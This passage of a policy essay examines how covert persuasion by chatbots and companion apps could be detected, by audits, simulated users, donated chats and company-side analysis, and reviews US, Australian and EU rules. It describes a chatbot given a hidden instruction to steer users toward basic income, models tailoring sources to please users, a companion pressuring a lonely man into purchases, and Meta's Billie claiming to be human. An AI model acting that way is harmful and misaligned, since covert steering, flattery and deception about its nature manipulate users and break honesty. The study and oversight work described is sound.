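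If the same replies had gone out privately, each user would have seen one strange answer and couldn't have known whether it was a glitch or a policy. Some would have posted screenshots, and claims this out of place would probably still have come to light. But screenshots are easy to fake, and they can't show how many other people got the same reply. If the attempt had been subtler, users might never have posted any. Few users in the UBI experiment, for example, would have thought a passing remark about basic income worth showing to anyone.

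### What outsiders lack

A journalist can save a social media post and a regulator can ask about it, but a chatbot conversation leaves no shared record, and sometimes no record at all. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that ChatGPT's answers disappear if the user is not logged in. Researchers also can't find out how a chatbot would have answered a question last month if nobody asked it then.

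Surviving records are hard to compare because every user gets different text. Each reply is partly random, and companies do not always announce changes to their models or system prompts. Memory features, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2024 and its main rivals later copied, also adapt replies to the person. If two people get different answers about a candidate, the cause could be any of these or a deliberate attempt to sway one of them.

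An operator can also spread its influence over many messages that each look harmless. In that experiment, the people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction had 92,308 conversations, and about 3.4% of these mentioned UBI. An inspector would have to read about 87 conversations at random for a 95% chance of finding one mention, which might be a single sentence in a chat about household bills. Reading more might even have reassured the inspector, because the chatbot opposed each user's own view and so the conversations as a whole contained arguments on both sides. To recognise the persuasion, the inspector would have needed to know what each user already thought.

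Confidentiality is a further obstacle, especially for companions, because the more a user confides, the stronger the case for keeping strangers from reading the conversation. Alicia Demanuele and Maggie Arai of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute warn that companion design encourages people to reveal their habits and fears in conversations that are rarely truly private. In *AI companions*, they also expect firms to build detailed psychological profiles from these conversations.

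Researchers generally have no right to see the data either. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes how technology companies have reduced the special access they once gave researchers, started charging for it or withdrawn it. EU rules give researchers access to some data from very large platforms, but the EU adopted them before ChatGPT existed.

If a model runs on the user's own phone or laptop, even the provider cannot see the conversations. Metaxa and Engler note that such models are usually smaller and less capable than those in data centres. That may not limit persuasion much, since the laptop-sized Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained was at least as persuasive as GPT-4o. Outsiders can download an open model and test it as often as they like, but they have no record of other people's conversations with it.

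### Asking the same questions every week

Researchers most commonly examine a chatbot from outside by auditing it, which means sending it chosen inputs and comparing the replies. A one-off audit soon goes out of date. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) tested how chatbots moderate prompts about elections. When the researchers repeated their test of Microsoft's Copilot, the share of prompts that triggered moderation had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish.

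Some researchers therefore ask AI models the same questions on a schedule. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. AI Watchman, the system behind *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), covers 421 social issues in English and Chinese. Metaxa and Engler, who work on it, report that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating an abortion-medication bill, and that refusals returned to normal a week later. They say this can't prove that OpenAI changed a policy, but without the weekly record nobody would have known to ask whether it had.

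Velez and colleagues argue that audits could also catch hidden persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Their own figures suggest that this could be cheap. The hidden instruction used about 11% of its openings to mention UBI. Suppose an ordinary chatbot would mention UBI in 1% of the same conversations. The number of conversations an auditor needs before and after the change, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

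(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ (0.11 − 0.01)² ≈ 85.

A computer could run that many in minutes. But the auditor would need to have thought of asking about universal basic income, and to have collected answers before the instruction took effect. An operator pushing a general left-wing or right-wing line would be easier to catch, because the slant would show up on many subjects.

Testing chatbots with identical prompts works best when they treat every user alike. The prompts usually come from an account with no history, so they miss anything a companion says only to a user whose fears or opinions it has learned. A fixed list of questions also can't adapt to the chatbot's replies. De Freitas's team avoided both problems by auditing how apps respond when a user says goodbye, which calls for much the same reply from any app, but political influence over months has no comparable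 moment to test.

### Simulated users with a past

Researchers can use invented users to test how a chatbot responds to people it has stored information about. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six language models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the questions and search results the same and changing only a short note about the user in the model's memory. Across 3,000 trials, a note that the user liked a particular publisher raised the share of answers citing that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. With a note that the user distrusted mainstream media, the models cited more right-leaning sources, and citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories rose by 6.3 points.

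An audit with blank accounts would have missed all of this. Nobody had told the models to persuade. They apparently gave answers that would please the user, but the effect on what a real user reads could be similar to that of deliberate persuasion.

Commercial products rarely let outsiders see or control the whole memory system. Hagar therefore connected the models behind ChatGPT and Claude to open-source software in which every instruction and memory was visible, instead of testing the products as customers use them. The experiment can show how a memory affects a model, but a company's own product might store different notes or use them differently.

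A few lines of memory are also a poor substitute for a long relationship. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) builds much longer histories of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a novel. Its simulated users reveal their preferences indirectly, for example while asking for help with an email. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has language models play people with an assigned age, home city, education and one of nine political outlooks.

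Simulated users do not always behave like people. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a test for mental-health chatbots, they wrote several faultless paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers made them more realistic, partly by telling them to leave when the conversation stopped being useful. That may suit a test of advice, but someone attached to a companion might stay for company long after the advice had ended. Researchers can use simulated users to find out what a companion says to someone with a certain past, but not whether a real person would believe it.

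### Conversations from volunteers

Researchers can obtain real conversations from the users who had them. EU data-protection law entitles users to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can then share. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used this method to collect 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

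Researchers studying slow influence need complete chat histories, which show the same person talking to the same system for months or years. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected such histories from 300 people and found longer conversations and more sustained use than among 300 heavy users in WildChat, a large public collection of chats. Researchers could search these histories for a subject that the chatbot kept raising.

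The people who donate chats are not typical, however. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared participants who did not donate their Character.AI chats with the 237 who did. Single people, long-standing users and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate. More intensive users were less likely to, so the sample probably under-represents some of the users who matter most for a study of dependence. The researchers' statistical correction can adjust only for differences that their model captures. Donors could also remove sensitive passages before sharing their chats, which is fair to them but may exclude the exchanges in which a companion had most influence.

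Companion transcripts also lack context. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) kept 145 of 553 donated conversations from Replika and Character.AI, removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The transcripts did not include the settings that users or platforms had given each character. If a character tells its user not to trust doctors, a reader can't tell whether the company, the character's creator or the user's requests led it to do so.

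### Anthropic's count of election conversations

Only the companies can examine conversations in very large numbers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures for 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September.

| What the conversation involved | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,400 |
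| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| A request for advice on whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| A request that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

No other method could have found such rare requests reliably. At the same rate, the 171,264 donated conversations would contain about 17 requests for voting advice, spread over several products and a much longer period.

Anthropic used a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which analyses conversations without showing them to anyone. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how it works. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a researcher's questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar open-ended answers. Claude then writes a short description of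 each group, and the tool drops groups with too few conversations or users. The researcher sees only the descriptions and the numbers.

The smallest figures are uncertain. With about 25 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.006% to 0.015%. Labelling mistakes by Claude could matter more. If it wrongly labelled one conversation in 10,000 as a request for voting advice, those mistakes alone would produce 25 cases, while any requests it missed would lower the count. In an earlier check of the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match the description of their group. That check covered conversation topics, so 3% is not an error rate for the election figures, but it is much larger than 0.01%.

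The figures also describe what users asked for, but persuasion depends on how Claude replied. A voter who asks where two candidates stand on housing could get a slanted summary, and the conversation would still count as a request for information. Researchers can use the tool to ask about Claude's behaviour, but the earlier check did not test how accurate those answers are. Claude would also be judging replies written by Claude, so it might not notice a slant that it shares.

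Slow, scattered persuasion would be especially hard to find this way. About 10% of conversations cover several topics, but the tool puts each conversation into a single group, so it could file a chat about rent under household budgets even if the chat included a remark about UBI. A researcher who suspected such persuasion could add a direct question about unprompted political opinions. But each study in the company's pilot with outside researchers drew a new random sample, so nobody could follow one user from month to month.

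Data from an ordinary week also understate how much people talk about politics when it matters most. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day in November touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters probably have weak opinions about those contests, and any persuasion on polling day has no time to fade before they vote. The September figures are good evidence that opportunities for political persuasion are rare in general, but weaker evidence that they are rare when a persuader would want them.

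Outsiders have to take all these numbers on trust because they can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic draws the sample, its model classifies the conversations, and its staff decide what to publish. The company has an interest in showing that people seldom ask Claude how to vote, though there is no sign that it misreported anything. Even its own researchers can't read the conversations to check a surprising result.

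Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company let research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit METR choose their own questions. Each studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the groups were free to publish unflattering findings. In early results from Oxford, users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, though the warmth could have been either the cause or the effect.

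The researchers in the pilot had more control over their questions than over the evidence. Anthropic ran the analyses itself, with partners it already knew. Its staff removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study because those groups described ways around its safeguards. They also withheld the results of one Oxford question, whose wording had probably produced misleading groups. The pilot did not cover products that customers build on Claude, so it would have missed any companion app running on Claude.

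### Server logs and privacy

Chatbots may be easier to inspect than all this suggests, because the provider often has every word of a conversation, whereas there is usually no record when a friend or a doorstep canvasser talks someone into something. The Cross-Border Data Forum summarises a study of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which found that most providers train on consumer chats by default and allow people to access them. On this view, law and privacy are the only obstacles to inspection.

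Investigators can also replay a conversation, which is impossible with a human persuader. Velez and colleagues reran participants' earlier chats with the hidden instruction added to see how often the model would have raised UBI. A regulator with a company's logs and system prompts could replay conversations with and without a suspicious instruction to see what it changed.

For chatbots that run on company servers, the objection is largely right. Reuters could reconstruct Thongbue Wongbandue's last conversations because a transcript survived, and courts can order companies to hand over other transcripts. But some companies are now giving up the ability to read users' chats. On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with Meta AI inside hardware the company cannot see into, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). The barrier to inspecting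 these chats is now technical rather than legal, as it is when a model runs on the user's own phone.

People have good reasons to want their conversations kept private, since anyone who can search them for political manipulation can also learn about their politics, illnesses and affairs. But without such searches, abuse is harder to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes this conflict in its business products. Some customers want the company to keep none of their data, but stolen accounts are hard to spot without monitoring traffic. Anthropic's solution is to store the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. A consumer version might keep chats under the user's control and release them only for an agreed check, but ordinary users have no IT department to manage that.

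Publishing only totals reduces the conflict but does not remove it. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the tool with invented medical chats and found that its summaries can still leak personal details to a determined attacker.

### Proposals for access

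CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) called on AI companies to build tools for donating conversations and to publish reports on how people use their products. It also considered having companies share data directly with researchers. Metaxa and Engler, however, argue from two decades of experience with social media that researchers can't rely on private firms for data and should build permanent monitoring systems of their own. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, is asking researchers what data they lack so that it can propose independent infrastructure.

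The People-First Chatbot Act, a July 2026 bill in the US Congress, would indirectly help Americans donate their chat histories to researchers, much as Europeans can. Any provider that keeps a user's chats would have to keep them in a portable form that people and computers can read. The bill would also generally stop companies from keeping chats for more than five years, which protects users but limits how far back researchers could look. According to the privacy group EPIC, it would require a warrant before companies gave police access to chats, as well as monthly assessments of risks such as emotional dependence. Unless outsiders can check those assessments, they will raise the same problem of trust as Anthropic's election figures.

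Regulators could also require companies to let approved auditors run simulated users inside the real product, with its memory on and its system prompts visible. That would remove the main limitation of Hagar's experiment without exposing anyone's private conversations. Auditors would learn what a companion is likely to say to a lonely person with firm political views, but they still wouldn't know what it has said to real users.

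## Companion chatbot laws in New York and California

New York and California both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that the laws followed the suicides of teenagers who had intense relationships with chatbots, including that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI. The laws mainly deal with self-harm and with whether users know they are talking to a machine, and neither mentions persuasion.

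### What the 2025 laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to DeFiore's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and California's took effect on 1 January 2026. The table summarises the duties in the New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| | New York | California |
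|---|---|---|
| Saying that the companion is not human | To every user, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | To any user, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; always to known minors, with a reminder and a suggested break every three hours |
| Self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect it and refer the user to a crisis service | A published protocol for preventing such content and referring the user to a crisis service |
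| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images and suggestions from known minors |
| Reports to the state | None | Yearly from July 2027, on crisis referrals and self-harm protocols |
| Who can go to court | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees |

Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue under both laws, but the New York State Senate's *§ 1703. Enforcement* (2025) mentions only the attorney general. The difference matters because the conversations are private. A user or a bereaved family may have the transcript, while the attorney general has to hear of the problem from someone. But a lawsuit takes time and money, and is distressing for a family.

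The reports California requires from companies will reveal little about users' relationships with chatbots. Companies must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their protocols. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, or only that the software got better at detecting distress or raised more false alarms. Companies don't have to report how attached users become or what the chatbot encourages them to do.

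### Which chatbots count as companions

California's definition covers AI that gives adaptive, human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), is based on a system's purpose rather than its capabilities. The system must be designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The word "and" connects these three conditions, so a system apparently has to meet all of them.

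A dedicated companion app such as Replika should meet both states' definitions. In New York, though, a company could try to avoid the law by removing the app's unprompted questions or its memory. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that the app might be no less engaging after such a change. Read literally, New York's definition would exclude even a warm chatbot if its memory of the user were erased every night.

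A general-purpose assistant that someone uses as a friend is harder to classify. California exempts chatbots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity and technical assistance. ChatGPT has many other uses, so Fraser and colleagues conclude that the law appears to cover it. In *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong also expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. New York exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT. However, Sam Altman has said ChatGPT should act like a friend if the user wants it to.

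Fraser and colleagues consider it unclear whether New York's law covers general-purpose assistants. They want regulators to include these systems because many of the worst known cases involved them. Coverage matters because far more people seem to use general-purpose assistants for company than use companion apps.

Neither definition depends on what a particular user wants. One person may use ChatGPT only for spreadsheets while another tells it about a divorce every night, but each law treats it as a companion for both or for neither. In California this has little effect on the spreadsheet user, because an adult has to see a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

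California exempts a game character that talks only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation on unrelated subjects. A shopkeeper who can only talk about swords is clearly exempt. If the shopkeeper runs on a language model, however, players may be able to get it to discuss their own lives, which makes it hard to say that it "cannot" do so. A soldier whose story includes depression might also lose the exemption, even if he never asks about the player, but he would count as a companion only if he could meet a player's social needs.

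New York's 2025 law has no exemption for games, so a game character counts as a companion if it meets the law's three conditions. A character that remembers the player from last week, asks how they feel and discusses their exams probably qualifies. A character that courts the player's knight probably doesn't, because the conversation is about the knight's life rather than the player's.

### Blocks, relationships and accountability

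Fraser and colleagues divide the rules for companion chatbots into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" keep some people away from a chatbot, for example through age checks, or stop it from producing certain content. Relational measures address the relationship between the user and the chatbot, for example by discouraging dependence. Accountability measures allow users, officials or courts to find out what a company has done and penalise it.

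Under this division, the self-harm protocols in New York and California count as blocks, and the fines, lawsuits and reports count as accountability. The only relational measures in the 2025 laws are the reminders that the companion isn't human and, for minors in California, the suggestion to take a break.

Australia's online safety code is stronger on blocks and accountability. Industry drafted it, and a government regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces it with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. It applies to services that can produce harmful material, such as pornography or instructions for violence, whether or not they act as companions. High-risk services must check users' ages, and companies must handle complaints, report every year and employ trust and safety staff. Websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, must require their customers to follow the code, which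 gives the regulator some control over models that people download and run themselves.

The Australian approach requires no definition of a companion chatbot, but a chatbot could make its user dependent, or campaign for a political party, without producing any of the material the code restricts.

OpenAI's own rules for ChatGPT go furthest on relationships. They treat emotional reliance on the chatbot as a problem in itself and require the model to respect the user's relationships with other people. When the system detects severe distress, it can move the user to a less emotive model and alert a child's parents. But OpenAI can change these rules at any time, and outsiders can do little to check whether ChatGPT follows them. The company also has to keep its customers, and when users complained that ChatGPT had become less emotional, it brought some of the intimacy back.

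Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's approach the most balanced and recommend adding relational measures like OpenAI's. The paper discloses that Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner.

### Reminders that the companion is a machine

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, defended the reminders in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). He accepted that users know they are talking to an AI, but argued that they start to react as if it were human. He believes a regular reminder interrupts the growth of feelings and attachment.

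The available evidence gives this argument little support. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had signed up to talk to an AI and still grew more attached to the warm versions. According to Fraser and colleagues, some users deliberately set aside what they know because doing so makes the conversation more rewarding.

Disclosure also did not make the chatbot less persuasive in Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees. These findings are only indirect evidence about New York's notice, because nobody in the experiments saw it every day for months. A better test would randomly assign some companion users to see the reminders and compare their attachment with that of users who did not see them.

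The timing of the notices is another weakness. New York's second reminder comes after three hours, but many conversations end long before that. Someone who talks to a companion for half an hour every evening would see one notice a day, at the start, before the conversation is underway.

A better argument for disclosure is that it imposes little burden and some people really are deceived, as Thongbue Wongbandue was by Meta's chatbot Billie. He lived in New Jersey, but New York's rule, had it applied, would have required a notice each day he used the chatbot. California's rule for adults might have protected him less, because it depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled, and someone with dementia may be misled when a reasonable person would not be. Billie insisted that it was real, so California's rule might still have required a notice. But neither 2025 law forbids a companion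 from claiming to be human right after the notice appears.

Officials can also enforce a disclosure rule without reading anyone's conversations, by opening the app and checking whether the notice appears. A more useful notice might warn users that the chatbot may have instructions to persuade them. Such a warning had some success in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but neither state requires one.

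### Stricter rules for children

Both states passed much stricter laws for children in 2026. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. Its successor, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after extensive use of ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the new law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

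GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of Adam's Law. Most of the law's duties start on 1 July 2027. From then, companies that admit children must by default turn off the chatbot's memory and push notifications, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, using excessive flattery or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. A ban on discouraging breaks should cover many manipulative farewells.

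The bans on simulated emotion and flattery fit the experimental evidence fairly well, since warm models increased attachment and flattering ones increased trust. Turning off memory may achieve less, because memory had little effect on closeness or enjoyment in two trials with adults.

Adam's Law also requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot and to submit to independent audits. Public prosecutors and children who suffer actual harm can sue. The audit reports that the attorney general obtains will stay confidential, but the attorney general will publish a yearly report on the audits starting in 2028.

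Children in California could lose the existing reminders when the law takes effect in January 2027, six months before stricter rules replace them. The law deletes the old duties to known minors, and the amended section sets no later date for the deletion.

New York's new law is shorter and in some ways broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, so it clearly covers assistants such as ChatGPT. A homework or customer-service bot is exempt only if it cannot talk about anything else. The law forbids twelve features, including flattery, claims to have a personal relationship with the user, unprompted questions about emotions, and outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal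 opinions or emotional appeals". The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

Such broad wording may forbid harmless or useful behaviour. The law bars a chatbot from suggesting that it is a fictional character who is alive, and it has no exemption for games. Read literally, it would forbid a game's wizard character, if run by a language model, from telling a 15-year-old player, "I am 300 years old."

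It also bars chatbots from using personal or health information that a child disclosed in an earlier session. If a child mentioned suicide on Monday, the chatbot would not be allowed to take this into account on Tuesday. California's restriction on memory has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general can write detailed rules, which might deal with both problems.

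Both laws will affect adults too, because companies have to find out who is a child. California lets companies either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. New York allows the features it forbids for minors only after a company has determined that the user is not a minor, so an adult who refuses an age check should get the restricted chatbot. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways of checking age and delete the data afterwards. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires companies to estimate users' ages.

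The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with onerous rules, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. An executive order cannot override state law the way an act of Congress can, and Congress has done little to regulate AI, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

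### A companion that argues for a candidate or a product

A companion chatbot could spend months praising a political candidate or a sponsor's skin cream to its user, while still disclosing every day that it is an AI and referring users to a crisis line when necessary.

| Law | Arguing for a candidate | Promoting a product |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 (all users) | Allowed | Allowed |
| California, 2025 (all users) | Allowed | Allowed |
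| California, 2026 (children) | Allowed, but without excessive flattery or claims to have feelings | The same limits, plus rules on advertising and on requests for money |
| New York, 2026 (children and users of unchecked age) | No personal opinions, emotional appeals or flattery; factual arguments allowed | The same |

Neither 2025 law would stop this companion. A Californian who discovered the campaign could not sue under the state's law, because the company would not have violated it. Both states direct their stricter rules at people under 18, who cannot vote, so most of the protections no longer apply once a company has confirmed that a user is an adult.

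New York's ban on personal opinions comes closest to a rule against political persuasion, and is likely to face a First Amendment challenge. It would forbid a companion from telling a teenager "I really hope she wins", but not from listing ten statistics that favour the candidate. A company could comply by having its chatbot concentrate on facts, the most persuasive strategy in the British experiments. The chatbot's brief remarks about universal basic income in the eight-week experiment would probably also have been legal, since it mentioned the policy as one idea under discussion.

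Adam's Law has more precise rules on selling. Companies may not target advertising at a child based on what the child has said about themselves in a chat, but they may show ads related to goods the child mentions in the current session. They must label all ads and take measures to stop a companion from asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

The restriction on advertising within a conversation does not apply to recommendations the user explicitly requests. It isn't clear whether a sponsored answer to such a request would count as an advertisement that needs a label. Even if it did, Salvi and colleagues' book experiment suggests a label might not help much.

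General consumer law still protects adults. Levy reports that eight states used such laws to sue OpenAI in October 2026. Laws against deceiving customers fit a hidden sales pitch better than a hidden political campaign, in which the user may not have bought anything.

### A duty to put the user first

Fraser and colleagues argue that no list of forbidden features will be enough, because companies gain a general power over people who rely on their chatbots. They propose a broad duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. Frei and Sparzynski, whom they cite, propose a similar duty, modelled on that of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who has to put another person's interests ahead of their own.

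The proposal's duty to prevent harm would do little about a companion that changed its user's vote, because a changed vote is not an injury in the usual sense. Its duty of loyalty would apply more directly. If a companion recommended a sponsor's mattress over a better and cheaper one, the company would be serving itself at the user's expense. Politics is harder, because the company could say it sincerely believed its candidate would be best for the user, and a court would not want to decide whether that was true. A workable rule might forbid companies from using the companion's relationship with the user for any undisclosed purpose of their own, whatever the merits of the candidate.

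The main objection to a duty to act in people's best interests is uncertainty. A company can't easily design a product around such a duty, and it will ask for a list of things it must do. Fraser and colleagues say this happened in Britain, where a planned broad duty of care for online platforms became a set of specific rules that protect companies from liability if they follow them. They want regulators to issue detailed guidance but not to treat compliance with it as proof that a company has met its duty. This would leave some uncertainty, and cautious companies might respond by making their chatbots blander for everyone.

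A duty of loyalty would have a practical advantage over rules about what a chatbot may write. A court would have to decide whose interests the company had served, and the evidence might be in the company's system prompts, training goals and contracts with sponsors, which the court could examine without reading other users' private conversations.

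## European and Chinese rules on manipulative and human-like AI

The European Union bans manipulation by AI directly, which neither New York nor California does. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and has applied since February 2025. It protects adults and children and covers every kind of AI system, so a court would not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But as Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, lawmakers did not write the ban with people's relationships with chatbots in mind. It would be hard to prove that a companion had broken it.

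### Technique, decision and harm

To enforce the EU's ban on manipulative AI, an authority has to establish three things. First, the AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Second, the technique aims to distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. Third, that decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes the ban as a step beyond the EU's rules on personal data and dominant platforms.

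A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to see. A companion chatbot is more likely to deceive its user, as Meta's chatbot Billie did by claiming to be a real woman, or to apply emotional pressure. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the ban. Under these guidelines, a system can be purposefully manipulative even if nobody at the company intended it to be, for example because it learned the tactic in training. Companies that make companions therefore can't defend clingy replies simply by showing that nobody asked for them.

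The Commission's guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and require a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. Manipulation that does no significant harm remains legal under the AI Act. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting is unpleasant, but the Commission does not regard that as significant harm.

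A related ban covers AI that exploits someone's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. It applies even if the AI uses no manipulative technique. Under the guidelines, loneliness does not count as such a situation, because anyone can be lonely. An authority might use this ban to protect a lonely user who is very old or deep in debt, but for other lonely adults it would have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

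### The case of a lonely subscriber

Suppose a companion app earns commission on an online wellbeing course that costs €15 a week. For several months, the companion tells a lonely 45-year-old man that it worries about him. It mentions the course on evenings when he is low and sounds hurt when he puts off the decision. He finally subscribes and pays €390 over the next half-year.

| Part of the ban | What the authority would have to show | Evidence that would help |
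|---|---|---|
| Technique | The companion used deceit or emotional pressure that went beyond ordinary selling | His full chat history, the system prompt, the training goals and the contract with the course's seller |
| Distorted decision | The pressure impaired his judgement, and he would not have subscribed without it | The company's own tests of the companion with and without the sales instruction |
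| Significant harm | The purchase seriously damaged his finances or health, or was likely to | Bank statements, medical records and complaints from other users |

No single message proves the technique, since a friend might also say "I worry about you when you're alone." The pattern appears only when someone reads months of conversation and notices that the worry always leads to the course. The company could reply that it was advertising, and the AI Act's preamble says that common, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. A system prompt telling the companion to make users feel guilty until they subscribe would largely settle the matter, because it would show both the technique and the company's aim of distorting users' decisions.

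Without such a prompt, the authority has to show an effect, which is hard to do from one man's case. He may also say that he wanted the course. Most participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment who had kept their book kept it again after learning that it was sponsored, so people who have been steered may not make good witnesses. A randomised test can show the effect across many users:

share of sales due to steering = (rate with steering − rate without) ÷ rate with steering

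In that experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when using an openly persuasive chatbot, compared with 26.8% when using a neutral one. If the steering put nobody off, it caused (61.2 − 26.8) ÷ 61.2 = 56% of the sponsored choices, so it is slightly more likely than not to have made the difference for any one buyer. Suppose a subtler companion raises sales from 10% of users to 15%. It causes a third of its sales, but any one buyer would probably have bought the course anyway. An authority could then have good evidence against the company's practice as a whole but poor evidence that it changed the decision of the man who complained. It might lack even the evidence about the practice if the company never ran the test.

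Harm may be the hardest part of the case to prove. How serious a €390 loss is depends on the person's income. The man could argue that the companion made him more anxious or dependent, but he was lonely before he downloaded it, and only a comparison with similar people who didn't use it would show how much it contributed. The law also mentions harm to groups. If 10,000 users each lost €390, the total would be €3.9 million, but it is unclear whether many small losses count as one significant harm.

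A hidden political campaign would be even harder to punish under this ban, because the authority would have to argue that a changed vote harmed other people or the public. An effect as small as the one in the universal basic income experiment would also hardly count as materially distorting anyone's behaviour.

### Why the Digital Services Act suits feeds better

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, covers services that carry other people's content. Its rules for online platforms apply to services that store what users post and spread it to the public, defined as a potentially unlimited number of people. A social media feed does this, while a companion writes a reply for one person. Some services do both. Character.AI, for example, lets users publish characters for others to talk to, so its public catalogue might count as a platform even though the conversations do not.

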